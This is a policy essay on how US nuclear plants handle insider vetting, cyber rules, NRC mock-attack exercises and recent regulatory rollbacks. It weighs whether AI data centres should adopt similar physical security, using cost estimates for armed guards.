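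The insider programme starts before employees can enter the protected area alone. The owner verifies their identity, examines their credit and criminal history and arranges a psychological assessment. Once employees have access, supervisors watch for worrying behaviour, and staff take random drug and alcohol tests. The owner also sends the FBI's Threat Screening Center information about everyone with access.

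A plant must report an actual or expected attack to the NRC within 15 minutes. Britain's bill would give data centres 24 hours to report an incident, which is reasonable for a suspicious login but far too long for an armed assault.

### How hacking became part of the threat

The NRC added cyber attack to its reactor security requirements in stages. According to the agency, an order in February 2002 dealt with weaknesses such as modem connections, and another in April 2003 required owners to prepare for further kinds of cyber attack. The agency's chairman supported explicitly including hacking in the 2007 version of the threat that plants must defend against (Klein, in *Chairman Klein's Comments on SECY-06-0219*). A separate cyber security rule, 10 CFR 73.54, followed in 2009.

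That rule covers computers and networks that serve safety, security or emergency preparedness. It requires owners to protect them against cyber attacks up to and including the design basis threat. Because the rule covers security systems, owners have to consider a hacker who disables the alarms to help a team of intruders. The rule does not cover a billing computer that affects none of these functions.

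Inspectors find far more faults in nuclear plants' cyber security than in their physical security. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 41 findings from 26 cyber inspections in 2025, or about 1.6 per inspection. That year's 259 other security inspections at these plants produced 20 findings, or about 0.08 per inspection. Almost all the findings were of very low significance, and the NRC expects the number to fall as the programmes mature. But the gap shows how much later plants began to work on cyber security, since routine cyber inspections started only in 2022.

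The NRC's *Cyber Security Event Notifications* (2015) introduced a separate duty to report cyber incidents, but by June 2026 no plant had made a report under it. Owners had instead used the existing channels for safety and security events. The NRC now proposes to drop the separate duty, which is a useful precedent for British operators worried about sending several reports on one intrusion.

### Mock attacks

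The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on nuclear plants since 1991. Before 2001 it tested each plant about once every eight years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). By 1998 the mock attackers had reached their goal at 27 of 57 plants (47%), even though owners had strengthened their defences before the tests. Lyman writes that the industry then persuaded the NRC to end the programme, but the agency revived it after staff took their objections to the press.

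In 2003 the GAO found that the exercises were still unrealistic. Plants knew when a test was coming and used more guards than on a normal day. The mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and participants carried rubber guns, which cannot simulate gunfire. The NRC (2003) replied that the GAO had misrepresented the high level of security at the plants.

The agency nevertheless changed the exercises and relaunched them in November 2004. A 2005 law required one at each plant at least every three years. A trained mock adversary force now plays the attackers, and electronic equipment registers simulated shots.

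In the version of the exercise used in 2025, inspectors first walked round the site and played through attacks on a model of it. They then designed scenarios to exploit the weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers tried to reach and "destroy" a complete target set while one group of guards fought them and another continued to protect the real plant. The owner knew that a mock attack was coming, which is hard to avoid when armed guards are on duty nearby.

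The NRC sorted the results into four categories:

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their protective strategy successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved the target set as a whole but lost part of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not show that their strategy worked | 2 |
| Indeterminate | A problem with the exercise made the result unclear | 0 |

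These 33 exercises took place at 18 sites, one of which was a factory handling highly enriched uranium. When an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the owner must promptly add temporary protection while it works on a permanent fix. The NRC can order more inspections or close a plant over serious security faults. However, for every exercise from 2018 to 2025 in which the defence failed, it classed the finding as having "very low" significance.

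Eight exercises in those eight years were ineffective. At about 18 inspections a year, that is roughly one for every 18 sites tested, near the bottom of the 5–10% annual failure rate that Lyman gives for plants. The fall from 47% is good evidence of improvement, because the official threat became tougher over the same period.

The figures are weaker evidence about any single plant. If a plant's guards would lose one attack in five, they would still win two exercises in a row 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). With a single exercise, the NRC would miss the weakness 80% of the time.

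### What the NRC is changing

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules. The following February, the NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed combining most routine security inspections and cutting them from 287 hours per plant each year to between 149 and 170. The staff also suggested that plant owners help write the attack scenarios and that the NRC stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective.

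The commissioners approved these proposals in April but went further on the mock attacks. Staff had wanted two NRC-run exercises at each inspection. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) keeps one, along with an inspection of an exercise run by the owner. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, NRC inspectors will only observe one exercise run by the owner. Cyber inspections will happen every three years instead of every two, which the staff acknowledged could delay the discovery of weaknesses.

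Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that owners know their plants best and can make the exercises more realistic. The NRC will still choose the target. Groom also expects both sides to learn more when they are not arguing about who won. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that inspectors will be able to focus on the most important security work.

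Owners know their plants well, which is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to let them run the test. An owner that fails the test may have to pay for more guards, so it benefits from an easier mock attack. Under the 2005 law, the NRC "shall conduct" the evaluations and must reduce conflicts of interest, and Lyman calls the new arrangement legally dubious. Dropping the labels will also remove the annual count of failures from the reports to Congress, making it harder for outsiders to tell whether the change has weakened security.

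In June 2026 the NRC proposed wider changes to the security rules themselves. They would:

- remove the minimum of ten armed responders and let each owner justify its own number
- let owners rely on police or other outside forces for some of the armed response, or for all of it with the commissioners' approval
- halve the number of tactical drills, from four a year to two
- require guards to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year
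- judge a plant by whether an attack could release more than a set dose of radiation, instead of whether it could damage the core

The NRC estimates that the changes would together save the industry and the agency $45 million to $52 million a year, or less than $1 million per plant. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Lyman objects that under the new test a meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island might not count as sabotage. Existing reactors could also meet the new standard by continuing to protect their cores as they do now.

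The proposal was probably still pending in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under Trump's order.

### Should AI data centres have nuclear security?

After the first strikes in the Gulf, former officials, lawyers and people in the industry told Bloomberg Government that companies should perhaps secure data centres more like nuclear plants. The comparison is most useful for the largest AI sites, but even there the dangers differ from those at a nuclear plant.

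A successful attack on a reactor could spread radiation and force people nearby to leave their homes. A fire in a server hall would do neither, but the loss of service may harm hospitals and banks far away. Stolen model weights could also do serious harm far away, and nobody can recover every copy. A fence protects a reactor better than it protects model weights, because the reactor's dangerous material stays in one place and attackers usually have to come to it. An AI developer may keep copies of a model at several sites.

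Data centres are also more numerous than nuclear plants, and companies build them much faster. The NRC completed 53 of its yearly access-control inspections at power plants in 2025, which suggests that it oversees about that many sites. The United States has thousands of data centres, though only a small fraction are large AI sites. Only two reactors came into operation in nearly 40 years under the previous licensing process, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, while a data centre can open within a year or two. If a regulator took as long to review each data centre's security plan as the NRC has taken to license reactors, it would delay the whole industry.

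### What ten guards would cost

Keeping the minimum of ten armed responders on duty around the clock takes 1,680 working hours a week, or 42 full-time guards. Allowing for holidays, illness and training, the owner might need 50. At an assumed $150,000 a year each for pay, training and equipment, they would cost about $7.5 million a year.

At Stargate UAE's expected cost of about $30 million per megawatt, the guards would add the following to the owner's costs:

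| Size of AI site | Cost to build | Guards' yearly cost as a share of building cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts | $30 billion | 0.025% |
| 100 megawatts | $3 billion | 0.25% |
| 10 megawatts | $300 million | 2.5% |
| 1 megawatt | $30 million | 25% |

The percentages also show how effective the guards would have to be to pay for themselves. At the largest site, they would have to cut the yearly chance of losing the whole site by 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000. At the smallest, they would have to prevent a total loss about once every four years, which is implausible. An ordinary data centre without costly AI chips is cheaper to build, so the guards would cost proportionally more there.

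The calculation leaves out barriers, alarms and the harm to people other than the owner. It also assumes that guards are the right defence, though they can do little against drones or hackers. The owner of a one-gigawatt site could easily afford the guards, but might get more protection by spending some of the $7.5 million on separate cooling controls or a second copy of its data.

Most data centres could rely on the police if the police could arrive in time. The NRC already has rules for newer nuclear plants that plan to rely on an outside force. The owner must delay attackers until that force can stop them, give it information about the site, offer it regular training, and describe its role in the plant's security plan (NRC). A data centre operator could adopt all four requirements without a new law if the local police agreed.

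### Who would set the limit

Mock attacks would be easier to copy than a permanent guard force. The NRC's 2025 method took about 393 hours of direct inspection at each plant every three years. Testing 50 large AI sites on the same schedule would take about 6,550 hours a year, roughly the work of four full-time inspectors. The mock attackers, their equipment and the disruption to the site would cost extra. The team would also need hackers and engineers, because an AI site can fail without anyone breaking in.

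Vetting at an AI data centre would have to start earlier than at a reactor. The NRC proposes to let reactor owners delay the full insider programme until they are about to load fuel, because fresh fuel poses little danger in storage. But someone could hide a listening device in a data centre's wall or alter a chip's firmware months before the first model arrives, so builders and suppliers need more attention than they would get under the nuclear timetable.

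The division of responsibility is the hardest part to copy. No agency has the power to set a design basis threat for American data centres, inspect them against it and close those that fail. Even if one did, the nuclear industry's design basis threat would be wrong for a leading AI model because, unlike the SL5 draft, it does not focus on foreign states.

A data centre version of the 1967 rule would excuse companies from defending against the foreign spies that worry AI developers most. Without that limit, a company could face an open-ended duty to defeat foreign armies as well as hackers. A workable rule would have to treat spying and military attack differently. For example, it could make the developer responsible for isolating its model from foreign spies, with intelligence and testing from the government, and leave defence against missiles and military drones to the armed forces.
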